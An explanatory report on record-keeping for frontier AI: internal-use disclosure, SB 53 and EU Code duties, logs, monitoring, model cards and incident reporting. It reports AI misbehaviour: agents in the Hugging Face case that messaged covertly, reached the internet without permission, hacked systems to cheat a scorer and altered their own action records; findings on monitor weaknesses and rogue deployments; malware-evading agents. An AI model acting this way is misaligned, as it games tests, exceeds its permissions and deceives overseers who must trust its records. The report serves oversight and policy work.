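A developer issues its system card and model report when a model goes on sale. By then its staff may have used the model for months to write code, run experiments or check the work of other models. Suppose Heron's developer trains a stronger successor, Heron 2, and has it write the safety tests for Heron 3. If Heron 2 writes weak tests, whether by mistake or on purpose, Heron 3 will pass them, and the error will carry over into Heron 3's model report.

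A model can be more dangerous inside a company than outside it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that internal models often have access to training infrastructure, safety tests, security controls and model weights that customers don't have. Staff may also run "helpful-only" versions, which have had no safety training. The model might misbehave on its own, or an employee might misuse it, and either could lead to sabotaged research, stolen weights or a large-scale attack.

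Released models can pose these risks too. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers any model that does privileged work for its developer, such as generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can also use it. That seems the right scope for a record, because a released model with permission to edit the training code can do more damage than an unreleased one that only summarises meetings.

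### How long models stay inside

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, according to Delaney and colleagues. Anthropic staff had access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model. When Anthropic announced it, the company gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own.

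Companies may now keep some models internal permanently. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They said staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some insiders think companies should stop training new models entirely.

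The sources are anonymous, and nobody outside the companies can judge the claim about control without seeing the tests. The claim that stronger models exist has better support. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased OpenAI models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. Neither company disputed that stronger models exist when it replied to Mills. OpenAI mentioned new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

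Companies also have a commercial reason to hold back a model that speeds up AI research, since selling it would help their competitors. If they hold it back, their most detailed model documentation will cover only their second-best models.

### What California receives

SB 53 requires a large developer's published framework to explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also review its safeguards when it decides whether to use a frontier model "extensively" within the company.

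Under California law, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It does so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. New York's law has nearly the same text.

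Neither law specifies what the summary should contain. A company could send two sentences saying it had assessed the risk and found it low, and an official might struggle to call that a violation. The duty also covers only catastrophic risk, so a company could hand half its research to AI agents and leave that out of the summary if it thought no catastrophe could follow. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that has to send the summaries.

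### The gap in the EU

The EU's Code of Practice has strong rules for the period before release. Signatories to its safety chapter, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, promise to assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life, including during development. They may continue developing or using a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. But the model report, which contains the evidence for that judgement, isn't due until the model goes on the market.

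Suppose that training Heron 2 takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP and its developer is large enough for California's full duties. If nothing goes wrong and the AI Office makes no special request, the two regulators would hear about the model at these times:

| Date | Event | California | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Training starts | Nothing | Notice that the model will cross the systemic-risk threshold |
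| January 15, 2027 | Staff start using Heron 2 | Nothing | Nothing |
| March 31, 2027 | First quarter ends | Summary of internal-use risk | Nothing |
| June 30, 2027 | Second quarter ends | Another summary | Nothing |
| July 1, 2027 | Heron 2 goes on sale | Public transparency report | Full model report |

California receives a summary after 75 days, which may contain very little detail, and the AI Office receives a detailed model report after 167 days. If the developer never sells Heron 2, it never has to submit the model report.

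The AI Office may get some hints about an internal model earlier. Heron 1's model report must describe how the developer uses Heron 1 to build or oversee other models, and how the developer's more advanced models may differ from it. A signatory must normally update the report on its most capable marketed model every six months, but it can skip the update if that model hasn't changed, even if the signatory has a much stronger model in-house. The AI Office can also ask for the company's internal safety records, though it would need some reason to ask.

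It is also somewhat unclear whether the AI Act applies to internal use. The Act's exclusion for internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which suggests that the Act applies to them before release. But Delaney and colleagues note that the Act doesn't explicitly state whether it covers internal use. The Code defines "use" to include a signatory's own use, but *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) describes the safety chapter as referring only indirectly to internal deployment for AI research.

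The Code already requires a company to provide an interim report when its full one is late. Regulators could fill most of the gap by requiring the same short report when staff first start using a model extensively.

### What a useful record contains

An official who wanted to understand the risk from Heron 2 would need to know:

- which model staff are using, how its abilities differ from those of the public model, and whether it has had safety training
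- what work it does, and how long it runs without human direction
- what it can read, change or launch, and which uses the company prohibits
- how the company monitors it, how much of its work people review, and whether anyone has tried to fool the monitors
- what has gone wrong, and what the company did about it

Charnock and colleagues propose a similar but longer list and pick out four items that would be useful without burdening companies much. One is the proportion of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews. This is a good choice because a falling proportion would show that people knew less and less about how the company was building its next model.

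Delaney and colleagues want companies to report minor misbehaviour too, such as a model trying to do something without authorisation, because reports limited to confirmed sabotage would leave out the early signs. They also ask each company to give the strongest arguments against its own conclusion, and to explain why it left out any standard type of evidence, so that readers can tell a deliberate omission from a test that nobody ran.

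Internal models change constantly, so a record also needs a rule for when to update it. Delaney and colleagues suggest a new report within 14 days if a change undermines the argument that internal use is safe, and a quarterly report in any case, to catch small changes that add up. If staff made Heron 2 3% faster at research every week, it would be about 47% faster after 13 weeks, although no single change would have seemed worth reporting.

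### What companies have disclosed so far

Anthropic has answered some of these questions in its published statements about Mythos Preview. It named the model, gave the date when staff first had it, and disclosed that helpful-only versions existed. It also set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before wide internal use. On failures, Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally trained the model against its own chain of thought, which monitors read, and that it was uncertain how far this had affected the model's reasoning. This disclosure is valuable because such training can teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

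Anthropic wrote that the model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development" and reported an average fourfold gain in staff productivity. A reader can't learn from either statement which systems the model could change or who had to approve the changes.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the outside evaluators had access to each company's most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. They assessed the models' abilities, alignment and monitoring, and concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

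An ordinary system card could not have supported that finding, because the finding depends on what the agents could access and who was watching them. The pilot directly covered three of the five items: the models, how staff used them and how companies monitored them. The agents' permissions probably informed the conclusion too. But the pilot was voluntary and covered only February 16 to March 16. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview partway through that period, which shows how quickly such an assessment can go out of date.

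Companies' descriptions of their own monitoring need independent testing. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring and securing internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A record stating only that "all agents are monitored" would have been accurate but misleading, because it would not have shown that the monitoring system had these weaknesses.

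Some outside reviews are less thorough. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of its August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

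### When AI does the research

The most consequential internal use of AI models may be AI research. If AI agents speed up that research, the next dangerous ability could arrive sooner than the company predicted in its framework, and a quarterly report could be out of date by the time it is read. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists the possibility of fully automated AI research among the problems California still has to address.

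In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). ARI's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), sets out a version of the idea. Under it, developers would send the federal government confidential quarterly disclosures, with figures an auditor could check, and describe how people oversee the automated research. They would report any material change within four business days.

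In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups complained that companies had not been fully transparent about loss of control over unreleased models. They called for mandatory independent evaluations and for more examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally.

Companies already voluntarily disclose a little about the work their models do internally. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI has written that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. The disclosure describes the kind of work the agent did, but not how much it did or how well.

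Delaney and colleagues suggest more useful figures, including the share of software tasks in the company's own code that a model can complete, and the computing power spent on experiments that AI designs compared with those that people design. Such figures would still need careful interpretation. If researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, the success rate could rise because the agents improved or because the researchers learned which tasks to hold back. It could also stay flat while the agents improved, if the researchers kept giving them harder work. A regulator also can't tell from a success rate how much of the finished work anyone checked. A company that publishes voluntarily can stop when the figures become embarrassing.

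### Secrecy, security and cost

The case for reporting is that it gives governments time to prepare. An official who learned in March that Heron 2 was far better at hacking than any public model could warn power companies and banks before July. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that companies publish information about research automation, and that Congress require them by law to disclose how they manage its risks.

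Publishing everything would do some harm. Figures on computing power could reveal a new training run long before release, and Charnock and colleagues worry that a company that learns a rival has sped up its automated research might do the same. Details of monitoring could help a malicious employee, or a misaligned model able to read the report, avoid detection. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend a confidential annex for insider threats and a public summary of the risks from the models themselves.

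Confidential reporting addresses most of the objections about competitors and attackers, but not the cost. Engineers may create and discard several variants of a model in a week, and some tests are expensive and hard to run reliably. Companies could limit the work by reporting only on their riskiest internal model and reusing recent test results that are still valid. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a company inventories its internal models, though they didn't estimate the total. A company that can't list the models with access to its training code probably needs that inventory anyway.

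A duty to report bad news can discourage a company from looking for it. Keeping the reports confidential helps only partly, because the regulator will still read them and could act on them. A company that searched thoroughly and found ten incidents could look worse than one that barely searched and found none. Regulators can reduce the incentive not to look by asking how each company searched for problems as well as how many it found.

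## Records kept after release: logs, monitoring and updates

Once Heron 1 goes on sale, its developer can no longer see everything that happens to it. Suppose a software company builds Heron 1 into an agent that screens job applications, and employers use that agent on their applicants. The developer, the software company and the employer would each hold part of the evidence needed to explain a bad decision. Any of them could also make a change that leaves the others' documents out of date.

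### What the toolmaker receives

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that downstream providers must legally receive, such as Heron's intended uses and how to connect it to other software. This is largely the same information that the *Model Documentation Form* marks for them. The list doesn't include test results, error rates or known weaknesses, so a toolmaker could receive every item and still not know whether Heron scores the same CV differently when the applicant's name changes.

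The hiring tool's provider will need that information for its own technical file, because the tool is a high-risk system. The Code of Practice lets downstream providers ask for further information. According to the transparency chapter reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a signatory must publish contact details for such requests. It must supply whatever a downstream provider needs to understand the model's abilities and limits or to comply with the Act. It has 14 days to answer, except in exceptional circumstances, and can still protect its trade secrets.

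The hiring toolmaker would do well to ask:

- how Heron's outputs vary with an applicant's sex, age or ethnicity
- what the developer did about bias in the training data
- how long this version of Heron will stay available
- what the developer's own servers record about each request, and for how long

The developer may be unable to answer the question about applicants, since it may never have tested Heron on CVs. The Code requires it to share information, but probably not to run a new test for one customer. In that case the toolmaker has to do the testing itself.

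The question about versions matters because the Code sets no notice period for changes. Even if the developer sends its updated documentation promptly, the web address could switch from Heron-1-March to Heron-1-June overnight, and the toolmaker's error rates would describe a model it no longer uses. A careful toolmaker would get a fixed version and a notice period written into its contract.

### What high-risk systems must log

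A log is a record that software writes automatically when something happens. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to keep logs throughout their lifetime. This duty starts in December 2027 for stand-alone systems like the hiring tool. The logs must help people spot when the system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, and help the provider and the user monitor it.

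The Act lists the fields that logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces from a street camera against a database. Their logs must include at least the start and end time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

Everyone else has to design logs that serve the general purposes. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests an inference log, which records each time the model produces an output, together with unique identifiers for datasets and training runs. An engineer who finds a bad output can then trace it back to the data used to train the model.

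The provider must keep any logs under its control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation using the system. The toolmaker probably controls the logs if the hiring tool runs on its servers, but an employer that installs the software on its own machines would hold them itself. Heron's developer has records of the requests it received, but these articles don't apply to it unless it provides a high-risk system of its own.

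Six months is short for this purpose. An applicant rejected in January might learn in September, from a former employee, that the tool marked down older candidates. By then, the only record of how the tool assessed her may be gone, even though Heron's developer must keep old versions of its model documentation for ten years. The Act sets six months as a minimum and requires the period to suit the system's purpose. For hiring, a sensible period would last at least as long as people have to bring a discrimination claim, although data protection law may limit it.

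Logs are also useless if nobody can find them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the records.

### One log entry, field by field

Suppose the hiring agent reads an application, gives it a score and emails the applicant a rejection. The email is an outside effect, because the company can apologise for it but can't unsend it. A good log entry might look like this:

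| Field | Example | Use to an investigator | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Event 88213; Heron request 7F3A | Finds the matching record at Heron's developer | Links two companies' data about one person |
| Time | March 6, 2028, 14:12:07 UTC | Puts events in order | Small |
| Versions | Tool 4.2; Heron-1-June; instructions version 19 | Allows a rerun with the same set-up | None |
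| Delegation | Recruiter R-114; "reject scores below 60"; may send email | Shows whether the agent stayed within its authority | Identifies an employee |
| Input | Application 5521, held in a separate store, with its hash | Shows what the agent read | High: work history, perhaps health or family details |
| Output | Score 54; "two-year career gap" | Gives the stated reason | High: a judgement about a person |
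| Action | Sent rejection template 3 to the applicant's address | Shows exactly what the agent did | Contact details |
| Human review | R-114 approved 40 rejections in 90 seconds | Shows whether anyone really checked | Monitors an employee's work |
| Result | Mail server accepted the message; no correction sent | Confirms the effect and any attempt to fix it | Small |

The applicant complains that the company rejected her because she had taken maternity leave. An investigator can find the entry from the time of the email and see that the agent had permission to reject anyone scoring below 60. The investigator can then compare version 19 of the instructions with version 18. If the toolmaker added a line about career gaps in version 19, that is the likely cause. If neither version mentions gaps, the investigator can run the same application through the same versions with the gap filled in,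 and see whether the score rises. Because models vary in their answers, this would take perhaps 50 runs with the gap and 50 without.

The rerun is better evidence than the stated reason, because Heron generated the words "two-year career gap" and they may not describe what actually lowered the score. The developer may also hold a hidden chain of thought for the same request, which the toolmaker never sees. The shared request number lets someone match the developer's record with the toolmaker's.

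The human-review field may be the most damaging one for the employer. Forty approvals in 90 seconds is a little over two seconds each, so the recruiter can't have read the applications. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs usually cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, versions and errors, which isn't enough when people and AI work together. Many serious failures come from confusion over who delegated what, or from oversight that nobody exercised. In this example, a log without the delegation and review fields would show only that the software scored an application and sent an email as instructed.

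Those fields also let an employer track how quickly its recruiters work, and the input and output fields hold intimate facts about people who didn't get the job. The toolmaker can reduce the risk by keeping applications in a separate store that few people can open and deleting them sooner than the rest of the log. If an applicant supplies her own copy of the file after the deletion, a matching hash still proves that it is the one the agent read.

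Hashing protects short pieces of data poorly. Anyone with a list of likely email addresses can hash each one and look for a match, so the log should identify people by random codes, and the table linking codes to people should be stored elsewhere.

### Looking for patterns across many users

A log entry covers only one event, so Heron's developer has to look for patterns across events to find out whether the model is causing wider harm. The Code's safety chapter, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to do this until they withdraw the model from the market, and to learn enough to judge whether its risks are still acceptable. If they sell their own products built on the model, they must monitor it there too.

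The Code gives eleven example methods, which a company must consider but doesn't have to use all of. Several rely on people sharing information, through user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, rewards for finding faults and regular talks with people the model affects. A company can also search for traces of its model in public code, known malware, forums and social media, or support academics and community groups who test it. It can use data only it holds, such as privacy-protecting logs, records of broken usage rules and the model's hidden chain of thought.

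A company needs a mix of monitoring methods because each one misses something. A fraudster who gets good help from Heron won't fill in a feedback form. The developer's logs may show that he asked for a polite letter that appears to come from a bank, but not that he sent it to a pensioner.

Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Signatories can't train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

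Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, following a written plan that forms part of the technical file. The European Commission's *Article 72* provides for guidance with a template for this plan by September 2, 2027. The duty starts for stand-alone systems three months after that date, so providers that wait for the template will have little time to prepare.

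The hiring tool shows why such a plan needs thought. Employers quickly notice when the tool recommends someone hopeless, but good applicants whom it rejects simply disappear from the data. The toolmaker can detect these errors only by having people reread a sample of rejected applications. Suppose 2% of rejections were wrong before an update and 4% are wrong after it. In a sample of 200, that is about four errors against eight, which could easily be chance. In a sample of 1,000 it is about 20 against 40. Chance would normally move the lower figure by only about nine either way:

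1.96 × √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 8.7

A plan that promises to "review rejected applications regularly" without a sample size may therefore miss a doubling of the error rate.

As a deployer, an employer must also monitor the tool according to its instructions and tell the provider what it finds. If the employer has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and inform the authorities and either the provider or the distributor.

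### Threat reports

Developers keep most monitoring results internal, but some publish a selection in threat reports, which describe how criminals and governments have misused their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

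One group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic considers its methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until it went undetected. A developer can test before release whether a model can write malware, but would struggle to predict a whole operation like this one. Other companies can now look for the same pattern in their own logs.

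In another case, criminals stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A log that identified users only by their key would have recorded the criminals' requests as the company's. To tell them apart, investigators would have needed other signs, such as a sudden change in location or in the kind of request.

The report is much less useful for estimating how common misuse is. Anthropic writes that the cases are its most notable and novel ones and "aren't typical misuse", so they can't be used to calculate a rate. It also reports finding no misuse of Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of illicit distillation, and notes that these models have strong safeguards against harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well be the reason, but fewer people may have had access to those models, or the people misusing them may have hidden it better.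 A usage report giving the number of active, flagged and banned accounts for each model would help readers choose between these explanations.

A separate analysis by Anthropic draws on 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or human investigators had detected them. The company used the findings to update the classifiers that detect its highest-risk users. This is a good use of monitoring records, though the analysis can only include people Anthropic caught.

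### When the model report has to change

Monitoring should eventually alter the documents that justified the release. Under the Code, a signatory must revise its model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its argument for the risks being acceptable. Suppose Heron 1 went on sale on March 1, 2026, and these things happened afterwards:

| Date | Event | Ground for revision | When the revision is due |
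|---|---|---|---|
| June | The developer lets Heron browse the web and run code | New tools | Before customers get them |
| July | A large bank connects Heron to its payment system | Changed use | Within a reasonable time |
| August | A rival's similar model almost disables a water plant | Near miss | Within a reasonable time |
| September | Outside researchers raise Heron's virology score from 40% to 53% with better prompts | Better tests | Within a reasonable time |

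More training or more computing power per answer would count in the same way as new tools. Any condition listed in the original report would also count.

The August row is included even though Heron wasn't involved, because the Code also counts serious incidents and near misses involving similar models from other companies. It defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. After OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, any signatory with a comparable model had good reason to check whether its own report still held. The rule is sensible because a weakness in one company's agents may well exist in another's, but it works only if companies learn about each other's failures through incident reporting.

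The September result is the most serious for Heron's developer, because its framework set a risk tier at 50% on that test. The developer has to get the revised report to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it, and a report is confirmed once everyone who must approve it has done so. If the developer learned of the result on September 7 and approved the revision on October 23, it would have until October 30 to send it, so the AI Office might not hear from the company for 53 days. The wait could be longer, because the 15-day extension for new reports also applies to revisions.

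Until the report arrives, Heron's developer judges alone whether the risk is still acceptable. If it concludes that the risk is no longer acceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it as necessary. A short notice within a few days of the discovery would let the AI Office ask questions while the answers could still affect the decision.

The six-monthly update is scheduled in case a company doesn't notice that its argument has weakened. It covers each of the signatory's most capable models on the market and comes with a change log explaining what changed and why. Besides the exception for unchanged models, a signatory can skip the update if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk.

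The exception for unchanged models does not account for changes outside the model. Heron's score rose from 40% to 53% even though no one had changed Heron. The general duty to revise should cover such a case, but only if the company notices it, and the scheduled update exists for companies that don't. The schedule also leaves out an older model that millions of people still use after its developer has released a stronger one.

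California's SB 53 is weaker here, because a better test from outside wouldn't trigger a new transparency report.

### Models that anyone can download and change

All this assumes that the developer can still see how its model is used and change it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and once people run it on their own machines, the developer receives no logs, can't ban anyone and can't replace a faulty version. The developer can still search forums and public code, or read what academics find. One of the Code's example safeguards is to hold back the weights at first and widen access as monitoring results come in, which lets the developer learn how people misuse the model while it can still respond.

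The law also leaves gaps in documentation. Suppose a company releases Wren, an open-weight model that took 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Wren is below the systemic-risk threshold, so its developer can use the Act's open-source exemption if it meets the conditions. A second company that fine-tunes Wren on medical textbooks would become a provider only if it used more than one third of Wren's training compute, and it would stay far below that. If a third company then builds the fine-tuned model into a high-risk product, it will need a technical file containing facts that neither of the other two was required to record.

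Voluntary model cards are often incomplete. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all (498) had a model card, and 376 had safety-specific fields, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy. The most popular models were no better documented than the others.

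Some of these results probably overstate how much the cards disclose. Chae and colleagues searched for keywords and counted 256 models as mentioning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Their keywords for that category include any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentioned "multilingual capabilities" would count.

A proposed safety card records a model's ancestry. The developer names the model it started from, any merging with other models, and any models that influenced it indirectly, for instance by writing its training data or grading its answers. For these indirect influences, the developer also describes which abilities or safety habits they may have passed on. Other sections cover safety training, resistance to misuse and what nobody has tested. The card also states that the results apply only to this release, and that anyone who modifies the model must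 update or replace the card and extend the ancestry section.

Suppose three models descend from Wren. WrenChat was trained on conversations generated by Heron, MedWren is a version of WrenChat trained on medical textbooks, and MedMix merges MedWren with another model. Researchers then discover that Heron gives dangerously wrong children's doses for a common drug. A hospital using MedMix could follow the cards back to Heron and learn that its model might have inherited the mistake, but only if all three developers had filled in their part. If each does so 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chain is complete only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

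Software could improve those odds for direct descent. A platform could fill in the parent model automatically and often check the entry by comparing the two models' weights, since light fine-tuning changes them only a little. Chae and colleagues suggest that platforms pass on machine-readable ancestry data with each new version, and that cards be cryptographically signed. If the signed card included a hash of the weights, a platform could also detect when someone had removed a model's safety training and uploaded the altered model under the old card.

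None of that would reveal the link between Heron and WrenChat, because comparing weights can't show where training data came from. WrenChat's developer also has a reason not to disclose the link if Heron's terms forbid using its outputs to train other models. Anthropic's threat report lists distillation as a harm alongside fraud and espionage, so a developer that disclosed distilling Claude without permission would be publicly admitting to one of those harms. The template lets developers tick "unknown" when asked whether they used synthetic data, and some would surely do so. Indirect influence is the part of a model's ancestry most likely to be missing from the records, and the hardest for outsiders to discover.

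The safety sections are a lot of work for small developers. They cover attempts to bypass safeguards, medical and legal advice, self-harm, child safety and bias, and developers should repeat the evaluation after any significant modification. A student who fine-tunes a model over a weekend won't do this. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that required disclosures often fail to help consumers, but argue that the readers of model cards are more expert. That is a fair point about readers, but it doesn't address the amount of work for small developers.

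They would also rewrite a common open-source licence so that anyone who passes on a model must keep the model card with it, in place of the copyright notice the licence now requires. They admit that breaches are hard to detect and to pursue across borders, so they also look to the platforms, which can remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. Hugging Face could start smaller by requiring only the ancestry fields, and only for models that pass a certain number of downloads, since an inherited fault in one of those would reach the most people.

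## Incident reports

Developers write incident reports because something has gone wrong, usually in a hurry and before anyone knows the cause, whereas they write most of their other records on a schedule or for a release. The reports go to a government body that may have to warn other companies or protect people in danger.

### What counts as an incident

Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice's safety chapter also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights.

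The Act's list doesn't mention cybersecurity, and its definitions override the Code's. A company whose model weights were stolen, but which could identify no other harm, might therefore argue that it had nothing to report. That argument would be weak, since the theft could count as serious harm to property, and the Code's drafters clearly expected companies to report such thefts.

California, New York and Illinois share a narrower definition, which comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

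- someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to elicit that behaviour

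If spies copied the weights of Heron 2, a developer that had signed the Code would have five days to tell the AI Office. Under California's SB 53, the developer would normally not have to report the theft until it had led to a death or injury, which could be months later or never. The law's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, though, which includes thefts that lead only to property damage.

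In the EU, a signatory may have to revise its model report after a near miss, but the near miss isn't reportable on its own. A report on a serious incident must include any related near misses the company has detected. The state laws don't use the term "near miss", but under them a model's deception of its developer can be reportable before anyone is hurt, while equally alarming behavior that doesn't involve deception would not be.

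### Deadlines and follow-up

New York's deadline comes from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), and Illinois's from the act published by the Illinois General Assembly.

| Where | Type of incident | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
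| EU | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Same |
| California | Any critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief that one has |
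| Illinois | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer learns enough for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| All three states | Incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the danger |

The EU reporting period can start long after the harm. If a hospital patient dies on March 1 and Heron's developer learns on April 10 that Heron was involved, the report is due on April 20. The developer must report even without proof if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that Heron caused the death.

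New York's wording may have a loophole. A company will usually have grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred before it formally determines that one has, and the word "or" might let it count the reporting deadline from the later date. Illinois avoided this by leaving out the formal determination.

Seventy-two hours is little time to investigate what a model did, but the states require very little information at first. Their forms cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it was associated with internal use. A developer that learns more later can choose to file an amended report, although New York's new oversight office can make rules requiring further information. Members of the public can also report incidents.

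The EU's follow-up duties are much stronger than those in the state laws. Signatories must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must also keep the documentation for at least five years after the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later. The state laws set no retention period for incident evidence.

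### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May 2026, OpenAI was training new research models as agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another, but some began leaving each other messages on an internal server. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), an OpenAI team saw an agent doing this in late May and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

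On July 4, heavy activity by the agents caused a server outage. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, but the leaders handling it didn't know about the messages or understand their importance. The company rebuilt the server and resumed its tests of hacking ability. By July 8 the agents had a new message board, and on July 11 they began breaking into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, after agents had also targeted its internal systems. On July 20, OpenAI linked the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion, and it announced its involvement the next day.

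On July 28, OpenAI (2026) added to that announcement, disclosing that the agents had used four accounts on other companies' services and that it had withdrawn the main model involved, an internal prototype, from research use. Alongside this update, Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem with contributions from OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's full technical report followed on August 26.

An independent investigation came out the same day. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored,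 so that they could cheat on it.

Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The attack didn't help the agents, because they were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make.

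The agents also researched how to alter the records of their own behaviour. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had run at least one command that differed from the one in the record. These changes were small, but they would have misled an investigator who assumed the transcripts were accurate.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which focused on July 7 to 13, so Wijk and colleagues didn't examine the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's response. They also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The restricted scope seems the most serious limitation, because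 a regulator would want to know why the sighting in late May didn't stop the tests, and no outsider investigated that.

### The nine items in an EU report

The Code lists nine items for a serious incident report. The initial report must cover the first seven to the best of the company's knowledge, while the root cause and related patterns can come later. The table shows how public information about the break-in could fill in the items.

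| Item | Example for the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Attack on Hugging Face from July 11; related activity from May 12 to July 19 |
| Harm and victims | Hugging Face lost control of some internal data and credentials; agents also used four accounts on other services |
| Chain of events | Agents shared messages, gained internet access, attacked Hugging Face, then attacked OpenAI |
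| Model involved | Mainly an internal research prototype; also GPT-5.6 Sol |
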